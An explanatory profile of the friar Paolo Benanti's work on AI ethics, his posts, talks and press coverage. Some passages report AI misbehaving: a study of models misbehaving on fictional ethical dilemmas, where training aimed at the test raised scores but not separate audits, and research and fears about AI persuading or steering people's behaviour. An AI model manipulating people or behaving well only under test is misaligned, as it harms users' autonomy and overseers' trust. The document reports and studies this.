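# Paolo Benanti on artificial intelligence: press profiles, interviews and public talks

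## Who Paolo Benanti is and why the press turns to him

Paolo Benanti, born in Rome in 1973, is an Italian Franciscan friar and moral theologian who works on the ethics of technology. He studied engineering before he joined his order, and he has sat on expert bodies of the Vatican, the Italian government and the United Nations. The international press usually introduces him as the pope's adviser on artificial intelligence, and the Associated Press' *The Vatican's top expert on AI ethics is a friar* (2024) called him the Vatican's "go-to person" on the subject. His interviews matter to the public debate on AI because the Catholic Church has made the technology one of its main public causes, and journalists tend to call him when they want the Church's thinking explained. People well outside the Church are listening to it too. In *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's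 AI encyclical*, McLellan (2026) found that technology leaders and policymakers were still taking up *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's formal teaching letter on AI, three months after its release.

### From engineering to moral theology

Benanti studied engineering at Rome's Sapienza University but left about a year short of the degree (the Associated Press profile has more detail). In 1999 he entered the Third Order Regular, a branch of the Franciscan family whose members put the letters TOR after their names. AICA (2024), a Catholic news agency, mistakenly gave him the initials OFM, which belong to the Friars Minor, a separate order. He studied theology in Assisi from 2001 to 2006, then moved to the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, where he earned a licentiate, the church degree below a doctorate, in 2008. He became a priest in 2009.

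He received his doctorate in moral theology in 2012. His dissertation, "The Cyborg. Body and Corporeality in the Age of the Posthuman", won the Bellarmino-Vedovato prize, according to his speaker's biography for the Lucy Institute's *RISE AI Conference* at the University of Notre Dame. He specialised in human enhancement and the body before turning to AI around 2015. He tells interviewers that he comes from an engineering background, which is true, but his training was an unfinished first degree in the 1990s. His standing as an expert rests on ethics, which affects how much weight to give his technical remarks.

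He taught at the Gregorian from 2008 to 2025 and is now an associate professor at LUISS University, also in Rome. The Lucy Institute gives those dates, as does Georgetown University's Berkley Center in *Paolo Benanti*. Older biographies still online, such as AI and Faith's *Fr. Paolo Benanti*, list him at the Gregorian. *Paolo Benanti*, from the conference organiser DLD, also lists an adjunct post at Seattle University.

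### His posts, and which of them he still holds

Benanti's Vatican work on AI began at the Pontifical Academy for Life, a study body that John Paul II founded in 1994. Its current rules, in the Holy See Press Office's *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), give it a mainly scientific task. The pope chooses up to seventy ordinary members without regard to religion, and membership does not authorize them to speak for the Church. They study questions about human life and dignity, meet in a yearly assembly, and share what they learn with Church leaders, medical institutions and the media.

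Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president, made Benanti a corresponding member in 2018, with a particular brief for AI. Pope Francis named him a full member on 12 February 2021. The Academy wanted him for the same expertise that the press does. Vatican News' *Pope names new members to Pontifical Academy for Life* (2021) quotes the Academy as saying that with Benanti and Maria Chiara Carrozza, a professor of industrial engineering who joined on the same day, it "acquires new skills on the topics of technologies".

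It is uncertain whether he still has the seat. The 2026 statutes set a five-year term, which the pope may renew until a member turns eighty. If the same term applied in 2021, Benanti's ran out in February 2026 unless Leo XIV renewed it. The Notre Dame biography lists him as a member, but it is from a conference held in October 2025, before that term would have ended.

On 26 October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres named Benanti to the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 38 experts. The Pontifical Gregorian University (2023) explained that the group would study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend how countries might govern it together, in time for a UN summit in September 2024. The United Nations listed Benanti as a Franciscan and a university lecturer, with no mention of the Holy See, so he served as an individual expert. The group delivered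 its final report in September 2024 and its work ended. Following one of its recommendations, the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI in August 2025, as IISD, a sustainable development institute, has reported. The Festival dell'Economia's *Paolo Benanti*, in the Italian economics festival's 2026 programme, still described him as the only Italian on the UN's AI committee, more than a year after the group's work had ended.

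Asked about enforcing rules on multinational companies, Benanti told the journalist Steffan Heuer that his experience in the UN group was that "we have no solution", because every country keeps its autonomy and markets and money have power of their own.

English-language reports tend to overstate Benanti's Italian post. On 5 January 2024 Alberto Barachini, the government undersecretary for media and publishing, announced that Benanti would preside over the AI Commission on Information, according to ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024). He replaced Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister, who had resigned earlier that day. Ten days later the photo captions in the Associated Press' *A Franciscan friar has the pope's ear on AI* (2024) called him head of "the Italian committee on Artificial Intelligence", which suggests a body in charge of national AI policy. The commission's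 remit was much narrower. The Pontifical Gregorian University (2024) placed it in the prime minister's department for information and publishing, and Benanti, in *Il giornalismo di fronte alle sfide dell'AI*, described its main work as studying how AI may affect that industry.

The day after the appointment, the Italian news outlet L'Indipendente (2024) described the commission as essentially a think tank, noted that it did not answer to the government's own department for digital transformation, and argued that nobody had made its role in government clear. It was right that the commission had limited powers, since the commission only studied and advised. But later in 2024 Barachini told Adnkronos (2024), an Italian news agency, that the commission's report had gone into the AI bill then before the Senate, and he named copyright protection, transparency about AI-made content and a new criminal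 offence for deepfakes. Barachini's department had created the commission, so he had good reason to promote it, but the law that parliament passed in September 2025 does contain a deepfake offence.

Georgetown and Notre Dame describe him as the commission's president in biographies written after he left the Gregorian, so he appears to have remained president at least into 2025. He had already worked for the Italian state as one of thirty experts the Ministry of Economic Development picked in late 2018 to draft a national AI strategy.

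The timing partly explains the press's interest. ChatGPT had made AI front-page news in late 2022. Benanti joined the UN group in October 2023 and took over the Italian commission in January 2024, and the Associated Press interviewed him ten days later. A friar in a brown habit who served on a UN group also gave editors a fresh angle on AI regulation.

### What "the pope's AI adviser" rests on

On 18 February 2023, Pope Francis named Benanti a consultor of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, a department of the Vatican's central administration (Pontifical Gregorian University, 2023). Since November 2019 he had held the equivalent role at the Pontifical Council for Culture, which that dicastery later absorbed. Of the appointments the Vatican has published for him, a consultorship is the closest to "AI adviser", a title none of them carries.

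A consultor is an outside expert who advises a department on request. *The Holy Father appoints new Consultors to the Dicastery* (2026), from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, shows how ordinary the role is. Leo XIV appointed twelve consultors to that department alone in one day, including several professors, a magazine editor and the chief executive of a Los Angeles investment firm. Consultors serve for five years, so Benanti's term runs until February 2028, and this is the Vatican post he is most likely to still hold.

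In an interview for the consultancy Roland Berger's magazine, Heuer (2025) asked Benanti why the Vatican needs an AI adviser. "The idea of me advising the Pope is a misunderstanding by the media," Benanti replied, calling himself "only a consultant". He said that when the Holy See has a specific question, it calls on people like him, and they write documents and have "some kind of dialogue". He added that he does not whisper into the pope's ear. The magazine still titled the interview *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*.

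He was probably understating his role a little. The Associated Press reported that he discussed AI with Francis, which is more contact than a consultorship requires. Heuer printed passages from Benanti beside passages from the speech that Francis gave to the G7 leaders in June 2024. Some of the pairs are only loosely connected, since many Catholic writers would say that human dignity requires human control over machines. Two are closer. Francis spoke of a "techno-human condition", a phrase in the subtitle of Benanti's 2018 book *Homo Faber*, although two American scholars, Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz, had used it as a book title in 2011. Francis also used "algor-ethics", Benanti's own word. This is decent evidence that Benanti's ideas reached the pope's speeches, but it doesn't show who drafted them or whether the ideas came from conversations, memos or his books.

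Benanti is still called the pope's AI adviser under Leo XIV, though there is less basis for the title than under Francis, who died in April 2025. In September 2026 the Austrian Catholic agency Kathpress called him Leo's AI adviser in *KI-Berater des Papstes*. DLD's speaker page for the same year describes him in the past tense as an adviser to Francis, while the economics festival used the present tense for the same role a year after Francis's death. It is unclear whether Leo has appointed him to any position.

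Leo gave the Vatican a formal body for its AI work in May 2026, when he approved an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which spans several departments (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Representatives of seven Vatican bodies attended its first meeting on 17 June (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*, 2026). They included the Dicastery for Culture and Education and the Academy for Life, to which Francis had appointed Benanti. He could plausibly influence the commission through these two bodies, but his appointments to them don't give him a seat on it. The safest description of him is "Vatican consultor on AI", which is roughly the wording that Georgetown and Notre Dame use.

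### The Rome Call and algor-ethics

Benanti's most concrete achievement at the Vatican is probably the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short statement of principles that the Academy for Life launched on 28 February 2020. The first to sign alongside the Academy were Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian innovation ministry. The signatories commit themselves to six principles:

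- transparency: people must be able to understand how an AI system works
- inclusion: the technology should serve the needs of everyone
- responsibility: those who design and deploy a system answer for it
- impartiality: developers should neither create bias nor act on it
- reliability: systems must work dependably
- security and privacy: systems must be secure and respect their users' privacy

Several people contributed to the Call. The RenAIssance Foundation (2023), which Francis established in 2021 to promote it, counts Benanti "among the main inspirers", but he is the foundation's scientific director, so this is not an independent assessment. Archbishop Paglia, the head of the Academy, was the Call's public face, and he had adopted Benanti's vocabulary by early 2020. Weeks before the launch, the Italian site OFCS quoted him arguing that if there is "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, there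 must also be "algoretica", the Italian form of Benanti's word.

Algor-ethics, also spelled algorethics, is Benanti's name for the study of how people can build moral values into algorithms and judge the algorithms by those values. The word also appears in the text of the Rome Call for AI Ethics.

Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call for AI Ethics at a ceremony in the Vatican on 10 January 2023. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, signed it, as did the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, which Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah heads. Representatives of Asian religions followed at Hiroshima in July 2024. Benanti told Heuer that the other faiths were "the most interesting part" of the project. His practical argument for involving them was about schools. He said that Christian institutions alone teach tens of millions of students, and that religions plan further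 ahead than the next quarter.

The Call is not binding, as Benanti acknowledges. He told Heuer that it is not a normative framework and that its promoters are not giving anyone "a stamp of approval". A sceptic would answer that a photograph with an archbishop works as one whatever the text says, and that it requires very little from a company. As a benefit, Benanti cited companies discovering some responsibility in their own processes and possibly requiring engineers to take ethics classes, but he did not name a product that any signatory had changed or dropped.

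### Main public appearances

- 2018: TEDx talk in Rome, followed by university lectures
- 2023: conversation with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on Smith's podcast *Tools and Weapons*
- January 2024: Associated Press profile, from an interview on 15 January
- February 2024: New York Times profile
- 17 February 2025: Heuer's interview for Roland Berger, held some time earlier
- 7 July 2025: interview with Shane Tews for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank
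- October 2025: AI ethics conference at Notre Dame
- January 2026: panel at the DLD conference in Munich
- September 2026: interview with the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*
- October 2026: ABC News report in Australia on his criticism of proposed copyright changes

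## The TEDx talk, the lectures and the 2023 podcast

Benanti presented his proposal to a general audience in *Algor-Ethics*, a talk at TEDxRoma in May 2018. He started from the view that innovation should help people develop without harming them or creating large imbalances across the world. He argued that this requires ethics alongside technology, so moral value has to be expressed in a form machines can understand. For this he wanted a "universal language" centred on the human being, which he called algor-ethics, to keep machines in the service of people.

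### Why a machine would need moral values

Benanti gave a fuller argument on 25 May 2018 at a conference in Rome, whose proceedings appeared as *Homo cyborg*, from the Church-backed Italian bioethics association Scienza & Vita. He argued that perfect data are impossible, though data scientists will say that an AI system that had them would make perfect choices. Data are a map of part of reality, he said, and a map that showed every passer-by and every leaf would be as complicated as the street itself and useless for finding the way. A machine's sensors therefore give it a reduced version of the world, so it can never guarantee the right choice. Because the system can fail, he concluded, ethics has to be part of its design and can't be added afterwards.

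This argument is sound, but it calls for care with any fallible decision-maker, since judges and loan officers also work from a reduced picture of the people in front of them. Benanti singled out machines because of the authority people give them. He imagined a man choosing whether to marry Marta or Maria. In antiquity the man would have asked an oracle, and after Rousseau he would have asked his heart. Soon he will ask Google, which has data on how his pulse and blood sugar changed each time he met either woman. Benanti called this a religious attitude to data.

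In a passage that Heuer printed, Benanti said that only humans perceive ethical value while machines work on numerical value, so the universal language has to translate ethical value into something "calculable for the machine". In the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*, he gave the example of a machine that can refuse someone a bank loan or affect their rights in a court. He said such a machine has to take in human moral values as well as execute code.

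Benanti told SIR, an Italian Catholic news agency, that algor-ethics would need tables of values, principles and norms in machine language, and that one possible model was to "insinuate" a kind of uncertainty into the machine. He was still suggesting this six years after the TEDx talk, in an interview that IHU (2024), a Brazilian Jesuit institute, published in Portuguese. He named mercy and equality as values for AI but put doubt first, and said that a ChatGPT able to doubt its own answers would be far more respectful of human nature. He also said that AI cannot receive a moral education because it is not a subject. So when he talks of machines "understanding" values, he probably means that they should respond to them correctly.

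Building in doubt is the most workable part of the proposal. A lender's software could refer an application to a person whenever its estimate is uncertain. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, developed a more ambitious version in *Human Compatible* (2019), in which a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it. Benanti's version is much less specific. A system can also be confident and wrong, and flagging uncertainty about whether an applicant will repay doesn't address whether repayment should be the only criterion.

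"Universal" is harder to defend, and Benanti himself gave some evidence against it in *Artificial intelligence changes the way we do all things* (2020), an interview with FBK, an Italian research foundation. He said two doctors can recommend different treatments without either being guilty of anything, because there is a large area in which different choices all seem to achieve some good. He also discussed a self-driving car that must sacrifice someone at an intersection. Germany, he said, had decided that the passenger's life counts the same as the pedestrian's, while the matter was less clear in the United States. He called fairness in such cases an open debate. He thought an ethics of virtues wins wider acceptance around the world than an ethics of rules, which may be true, although virtues are harder to put into a table.

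In January 2023 he proposed a different route to universality, through the religions. He was talking to Microsoft's Brad Smith for *Father Paolo Benanti*, an episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons, in the week that Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call. "Three and a half billion believers", he said, were agreeing on something for the first time: that technology is a gift and a tool, and also a terrible weapon. He said the agreement began with personal contacts, including a shared attachment to the football club AS Roma among Catholics, Muslims and Jews in the city. He wanted to take the Call to Japan next, because the atomic bomb had shown that human power needs a universal direction. However, only a few leaders had signed, and nobody had asked the billions of believers whether they agreed. Even a sincere agreement this general gives the engineer of a self-driving car very little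 to work with.

### The value inside an "if"

Smith asked what engineers should take from the Rome Call, and Benanti replied with his clearest argument for algor-ethics. He said that software is a chain of "if this then that" statements, and that every time a programmer writes "if this", the condition involves ethical as well as numerical values.

A hypothetical lender's cut-off shows what he means. Suppose 200 people apply for a loan, and a model puts each one's risk of default between 10% and 20%, with an average of 15%. A program that lends only below 10% refuses them all. If the bank raises the cut-off to 20%, it accepts the whole group, of whom about 170 will repay and 30 will default. Even a perfectly accurate model doesn't determine which cut-off the bank should use.

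An economist would reply that the bank can calculate the cut-off. It should lend as long as the expected profit from repayment exceeds the expected loss from default. At a 10% risk the two are equal when one default costs as much as nine good loans earn, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. At 20%, they are equal when it costs as much as four good loans earn. If only the bank's money matters, the bank can work out this ratio from its accounts and set the cut-off accordingly. The calculation doesn't settle whether the 170 people who would have repaid should count for something, or how to weigh the damage that a default does to the 30 borrowers. Benanti made this complaint about mortgages in a talk for Microsoft, which the company summarized in *AI*, saying that a narrowly designed algorithm could treat creditworthiness purely as economic value.

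The argument holds for this kind of condition, but not for "every" condition. Many conditions only check whether a file exists or a printer has paper, and calling those "ethical" would make the word meaningless.

The argument also fits modern AI less well than it fits the software Benanti studied in the 1990s. Nobody writes most of the conditions in a learned model. Developers choose data and an objective, such as predicting the next word or earning high ratings from human judges, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on that objective. The argument often still holds in a bank, where a learned model estimates the risk but a person writes the cut-off. A chatbot, however, may have no single line of code that decides how frankly it discusses a diagnosis. Developers still make value choices, but they make them earlier, when they select the data, instruct the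 raters and define success, and those choices are harder for an outsider to find. Benanti's 2018 point about data as a reduced map covers this case better than his 2023 point about "if this".

In 2018, Benanti proposed that people translate values into a language for machines. Anthropic and OpenAI instead describe the values they want in long documents of ordinary prose and train their models to follow them. Training does convert the values into numbers, but an ethicist could not read and check those numbers as they could a table of values.

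In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the company's constitution for Claude, which explains how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but made no difference in separate audits. Benanti was right that developers would need to get moral values into machines, but the special language turned out to be mostly unnecessary. The unsolved problem is knowing whether models will act on those values in situations that nobody tested.

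### Who stays in control

His Oxford colloquium dealt with what happens after people hand a decision to a machine. The abstract of the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Algorethics* starts with web searches, loan applications, job hunting and dating platforms, where algorithms run in the background, so people hardly notice them. Benanti proposed to ask which decisions a machine may take without human control, how to manage the bad outcomes, and how to avoid removing humans from the process. His commentators were Onora O'Neill, a moral philosopher who has written widely on trust and accountability, and John Finnis, a leading theorist of natural law.

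These questions improve on the 2018 proposal, because choosing a machine's values well does not settle who is responsible for its decisions. But a human presence is a weak safeguard by itself. A clerk who confirms every score the lender's software produces may have no influence on any of the 200 applications, despite being formally in control of them.

### Robert Moses's bridges

Benanti also argued in the podcast that every technological artifact is "a displacement of power" and "a form of order". He told Smith he learned this as a doctoral student at Georgetown, when a professor took him to see a highway between Manhattan and Long Island and asked him what he saw. The right answer was concrete and asphalt. The professor then had him read the life of Robert Moses, the official who planned the road. Moses wanted the best part of the city for what he regarded as the best part of society, and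 he built the parkway bridges so that public transport could not pass.

In the podcast transcript, Moses makes the bridges "taller than the standard", which would have let the buses through. The word should be "lower", and Benanti told the story correctly a year later at the University of Notre Dame. Grashorn (2024), in *Visit by Fr. Paolo Benanti, AI advisor to Pope Francis*, dates that lecture to 7 February 2024. In the recording, ThinkND's *Algorethics, Potentiality and Challenges in the Age of AI*, he said that the bridges were two feet lower than the standard, so that only car owners, at the time mostly the white middle class, could reach the park at Jones Beach. He also used the phrase "disposition of power", which is clearer English for what he seems to mean, that an artifact arranges who can do what.

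At Notre Dame he credited his sources as well. The story comes from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974), and Caro got it from Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's longtime aides. The political theorist Langdon Winner made it famous in his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Benanti acknowledged that critics dispute whether Moses built the bridges low for that reason, but he did not discuss their objections, which are serious.

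Bernward Joerges, a German sociologist, set them out in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). New York already barred buses and commercial vehicles from the parkways, so the low bridges didn't exclude any vehicles that the law allowed. Low bridges were normal on American parkways, which planners designed for leisure driving, and higher ones cost more. People without cars could also get to the beach by other roads. Joerges thought Winner had turned a doubtful anecdote into a parable, and that scholars kept repeating it because it had the moral they wanted.

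Measurements gave the story back some of its force. In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, compared bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on older parkways north of the city. Average clearances were:

| Parkway | Average clearance |
|---|---|
| Southern State (Moses) | 107.6 inches (2.73 m) |
| Bronx River | 115.6 inches (2.94 m) |
| Hutchinson River | 121.6 inches (3.09 m) |
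| Saw Mill River | 123.2 inches (3.13 m) |

Moses's bridges were lower by 8 to 16 inches on average, less than the two feet Benanti gave. This fits Shapiro's account, in which Moses wanted a barrier that later politicians couldn't repeal as easily as a law, and the evidence for that intention is decent. The evidence that the lower height affected who reached the beach is poor, because a twelve-foot bus, the height Winner gave, would not have fitted under the average bridge on any of the four roads.

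Benanti's general claim does not depend on the Moses example, because Winner had better ones. One was the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. The machine was expensive and suited large farms. By Winner's figures, California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs by the end of the 1970s. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. The harvester is a better model for AI than Moses's bridges because it shows that a design can shift power without malicious intent, and the evidence is who gained and who lost.

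The word "every" is still too strong. If any effect on anyone counts as an arrangement of power, the claim is trivially true of any object. Benanti could also accept a correction based on Joerges's objections, that a low bridge excludes people only in combination with traffic laws, bus routes and the price of a car. Similarly, the effect of a lending model depends on things outside its code, such as whether the applicant can appeal or try another bank.

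### From bridges to behaviour

In most of the Notre Dame lecture, Benanti applied the lesson of the bridges to AI. He first separated tools with one purpose, such as a pen, from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which change how people do almost everything. He placed AI in the second group and argued that such technologies also carry a view of the world. To support this, he contrasted Samuel Insull, who spread electricity in America by lowering its price, with Lenin's state plan for electrifying Russia. He saw a similar conflict today between a Western model that would "democratize" AI and the model of non-democratic countries. The contrast between Insull and Lenin is too simple, because Insull built monopolies and favoured state regulation of them. A few companies gained a great deal of control as power became cheap for everyone.

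He then described language as the tool that makes the invisible visible. If I tell you I am sad, you learn something you could not have seen. Laws, family histories and plans for the future all depend on language. He argued that printing changed how Europeans thought about space, time and themselves, and that large language models could bring a change on a similar scale, because machines now handle language much as we do.

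He feared that they would use it to steer us. He took the idea from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control through feedback, in which a machine adjusts to what its sensor detects. According to Benanti, Martin Heidegger saw that the loop could run either way. A teenager touching a phone may be controlling the screen or may be controlled by the notifications. Benanti said this was no different from the problem of Moses's bridges. He also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking, and suggested that a talking machine could act as a "system zero" that sets off only the fast kind, leaving people to live on autopilot.

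The evidence he offered for this was loose. He credited Kahneman with an experiment in which judges became 75% more likely to grant parole after a coffee. The finding comes from Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011), who studied Israeli parole rulings and found that approvals started at about 65% after a food break and fell towards zero before the next one. Other researchers soon objected that the order of the cases was not random. Benanti also said that painting an insect on the urinals at Amsterdam's airport had halved a cleaning bill of 2 million, but Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*, which popularised the story, gives an 80% drop in spillage. Nudges may also do much less than he supposed. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected a large set of nudge studies for journals' tendency to publish positive results and found no clear evidence of an average effect.

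So the lecture doesn't support his conclusion that AI is "the perfect system to change and control our behavior". Later experiments support the more modest claim that AI can be more persuasive than people, which is far short of control. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two sides weren't equally persuasive.

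Benanti again proposed algor-ethics as the remedy, now describing it as an "ethical guardrail" that people write and machines execute. He gave no test for deciding what the guardrail should block, though a reminder to take one's medicine and a notification meant to keep a teenager scrolling both change behaviour. The term had also become broader. In 2020 he told FBK that it meant the development of algorithmic tools for ethically sensitive matters, but the abstract for the Notre Dame lecture, the Lucy Family Institute's *Algorethics*, describes a field of study that examines transparency, bias and accountability. The second meaning is easier to defend, because people can scrutinise a lending system without first agreeing on a universal language. By 2025 the stated aim of algor-ethics, in the subtitle of his lecture *The Time is Out of Joint* at the university in Reggio Calabria, was "to tame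 computational power".

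## The 2024 profiles by the Associated Press and The New York Times

Two press profiles in early 2024 brought Benanti's views to a much wider audience than his lectures had. Frances D'Emilio of the Associated Press interviewed him on 15 January, during a break from teaching at the Gregorian. In the New York Times profile *The friar who became the Vatican's go-to guy on AI*, published a few weeks later, Horowitz (2024) described walking to work with him. Benanti talked about who does the work behind AI, who may lose out because of it and who should have authority over it, and neither article uses the word algor-ethics.

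### Governance and democracy

Benanti told D'Emilio that perhaps the greatest question of these times was the difference between "a man who exists and a machine that functions". The philosopher Miguel Benasayag had already used the same contrast as the title of a 2018 book, *Fonctionner ou exister?* A machine loses its worth when it stops working, but a person who falls ill or loses a job is worth as much as before. This difference is a reason to protect people whose work a machine can do better, though it doesn't help predict what machines will be able to do.

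On policy, Benanti said the problem was governance rather than use, and that ethics comes in by "finding the right level of use inside a social context". He seems to have meant that the same system can do good or harm depending on who decides how it is used. He thought AI could make medicine cheaper and help doctors treat more people. But depending on its rules, a hospital could use the same diagnostic model to give its doctors a second opinion or to turn patients away before they see a doctor.

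He also told the Associated Press that regulation shouldn't limit the development of AI, only keep it compatible with democracy, which he called a "fragile system". This works for the hospital, but less well for two of his own complaints, about underpaid data workers and training on copyrighted books, because both concern what companies do before anyone uses the product. Rules against either would make development more expensive and probably slower. He would be more consistent if he said some limits on development are worth having.

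Benanti was blunter in the New York Times profile. Horowitz reports that he doesn't believe the industry can regulate itself, and that he told ambassadors at a conference of the Knights of Malta that without global governance "the risk is social collapse". The profile mentions several dangers that could contribute, including disinformation, widening inequality and sudden unemployment. These are serious, but a country can suffer all of them without collapsing, and the profile doesn't quote Benanti on how they would cause a collapse. The warning is also hard to reconcile with his remark to Heuer that the UN group had no solution for enforcement. If both statements are right, the outlook is very bad, but more likely he gave the diplomats the strongest version of the case for a treaty.

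### The people who label the data

Benanti told D'Emilio that the West's best AI tools were "trained with underpaid workers from English-speaking former colonies", and that he didn't want people to remember this as the time when rich countries extracted "cognitive resources" from the global South.

There was good evidence for this at the time. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had used a contractor, Sama, whose Kenyan workers read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help build a filter for ChatGPT. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work.

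Koebler (2026), in *AI Is African Intelligence*, found Kenyans still doing underpaid work behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots, and described a new organisation, the Data Labelers Association, that is fighting for better treatment. More than 100 former outsourcing workers in Kenya are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative, according to Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. Newer models still depend on such work. For example, people have to sort and annotate material before a system can learn to write autopsy reports, according to AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025).

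But Benanti's description of who does the work is too narrow. Venezuelans, most of whom speak Spanish, labelled a lot of data for self-driving cars after their economy collapsed. In the United States, the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes data workers with low wages, unpaid training time and no mental health protections. Companies have also started to pay doctors and lawyers well to write and grade harder material. A colonial past helps explain why Kenya has many fluent English speakers who will work for little, but companies look for cheap labour in other places too.

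The colonial comparison has since appeared in papal teaching. Michigan Public (2026) reported Leo XIV's warning that AI could become a new form of colonialism, and noted that writers such as Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, had long made the same criticism. Benanti was one of many people to make the comparison, though he was early to do so within the Vatican.

### Jobs

Benanti feared that the shift to AI would be so abrupt that whole professions would be left with menial work or none. Horowitz reports that Benanti expected this to strip people of dignity, cause "despair" and raise enormous questions about redistributing wealth. Benanti didn't propose a tax or a basic income. His own contrast between existing and functioning implies that losing a job can't take away a person's dignity, so by "dignity" he presumably meant people's standing and sense of purpose.

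He was also considering how AI could support Italy's economy as its population ages and shrinks. If the workforce fell by 1% a year, it would be about 18% smaller after twenty years, and each remaining worker would have to produce about 22% more to keep total output the same. AI could supply some of that increase. But individuals could still lose out, because a translator who loses her work to AI at fifty can't easily fill a nursing vacancy.

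Evidence from 2025 partly supported his fear. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption across the American labour market in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release.

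These findings are compatible because employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone, and a loss confined to one age group hardly shows in national figures. This change is slower than the shock Benanti described. But both studies end in 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since, so the studies can't rule out the abrupt change he feared.

### Copyright and oracles

Benanti's Italian commission was studying ways to protect the country's writers when Horowitz met him. He thought AI companies should be liable for training chatbots on copyrighted sources, but worried this would be hard to prove because the companies are "black boxes".

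Proof was less of an obstacle than he expected. Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) describes a class action that accused Anthropic of training on pirated copies of hundreds of thousands of books. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A court can order a company to disclose which files it downloaded, so the authors didn't have to find their sentences inside the model.

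But the settlement didn't establish the liability Benanti wanted. In June 2025 William Alsup, the judge in the case, had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use under American law. Anthropic still faced liability because it had acquired and kept pirated copies. On that reasoning, a company that buys one copy of each book owes the author nothing further for training on it. Writers who want more need a different law or ruling more than they need access to the black box.

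The opacity of AI also bothered Benanti as a theologian. He told Horowitz that Roman augurs had looked to the flight of birds for direction, and that AI, with its huge store of data about people's bodies, feelings and preferences, could become a new oracle that determines decisions and replaces God with false idols. He had made the same argument in 2018, using the example of a man who asks Google whom to marry.

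The comparison with augurs is unfair in one respect. The birds had no connection with how a battle would go, but a model's advice may be right far more often than chance, and people can check whether it is. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials showed it was effective. So it is sometimes reasonable to follow advice one can't explain. Benanti's warning is much stronger for decisions like marriage, because nobody can test that advice in a trial.

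### The friar and the machine

Both profiles contrast an old religious order with a new technology. D'Emilio began with the plain brown robes of a "medieval Franciscan order". Horowitz began before dawn in the bell tower of a sixteenth-century monastery above the Roman Forum, then followed Benanti through the traffic. He described Benanti's robes as black, with blue jeans showing underneath.

Horowitz wrote that Benanti loved *The Lord of the Rings* and Dungeons & Dragons, collected badges as a Boy Scout, and tried without success to make a Texas Instruments home computer play video games. He studied engineering until it took the mystery out of machines ("I simply broke the magic"). In 1999 he went to a Franciscan church in Umbria with his girlfriend, who thought he needed more God in his life. By the end of the year he had left her and joined the order.

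Journalists then reused this portrayal. Heuer's introduction for Roland Berger a year later mentions the monastery and Dungeons & Dragons and compares the Gregorian to Harvard, all of which Horowitz's profile also does. Heuer added a mention of an Apple Watch and called Benanti the Vatican's "semi-official voice" on technological progress, which is too strong a label for a consultor.

Because Benanti gave up engineering and took a vow of poverty, he has an obvious reason to ask what technology is for, and he can talk about redistributing wealth without seeming to protect his own. The contrast also makes a dry subject readable.

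Much of Benanti's career has been conventional, and a Franciscan professor with opinions about new technology is less of a novelty than either profile suggests. By 2024 he was an established professor with a doctorate on cyborgs, so AI was a fairly natural next subject. The word "monastery" is also misleading, because it suggests a monk. Monks traditionally belong to one house and live apart from the world, while friars work among other people. Franciscans have taught in universities since the thirteenth century, including Roger Bacon, who wrote on optics.

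Portraying Benanti as a lone friar also draws attention away from the Church and his connections in it. He was a twelve-year-old scout when he met Vincenzo Paglia, then a parish priest and later his superior at the Academy for Life. (Horowitz calls Paglia a cardinal at one point, but he was an archbishop.) The Vatican's dealings with Silicon Valley did not depend on Benanti either. Religion News Service traces them to about 2016 and the Minerva Dialogues, a series of meetings in Rome between church officials and technology leaders such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Bishop Paul Tighe of the culture department became the Vatican's regular envoy to the industry.

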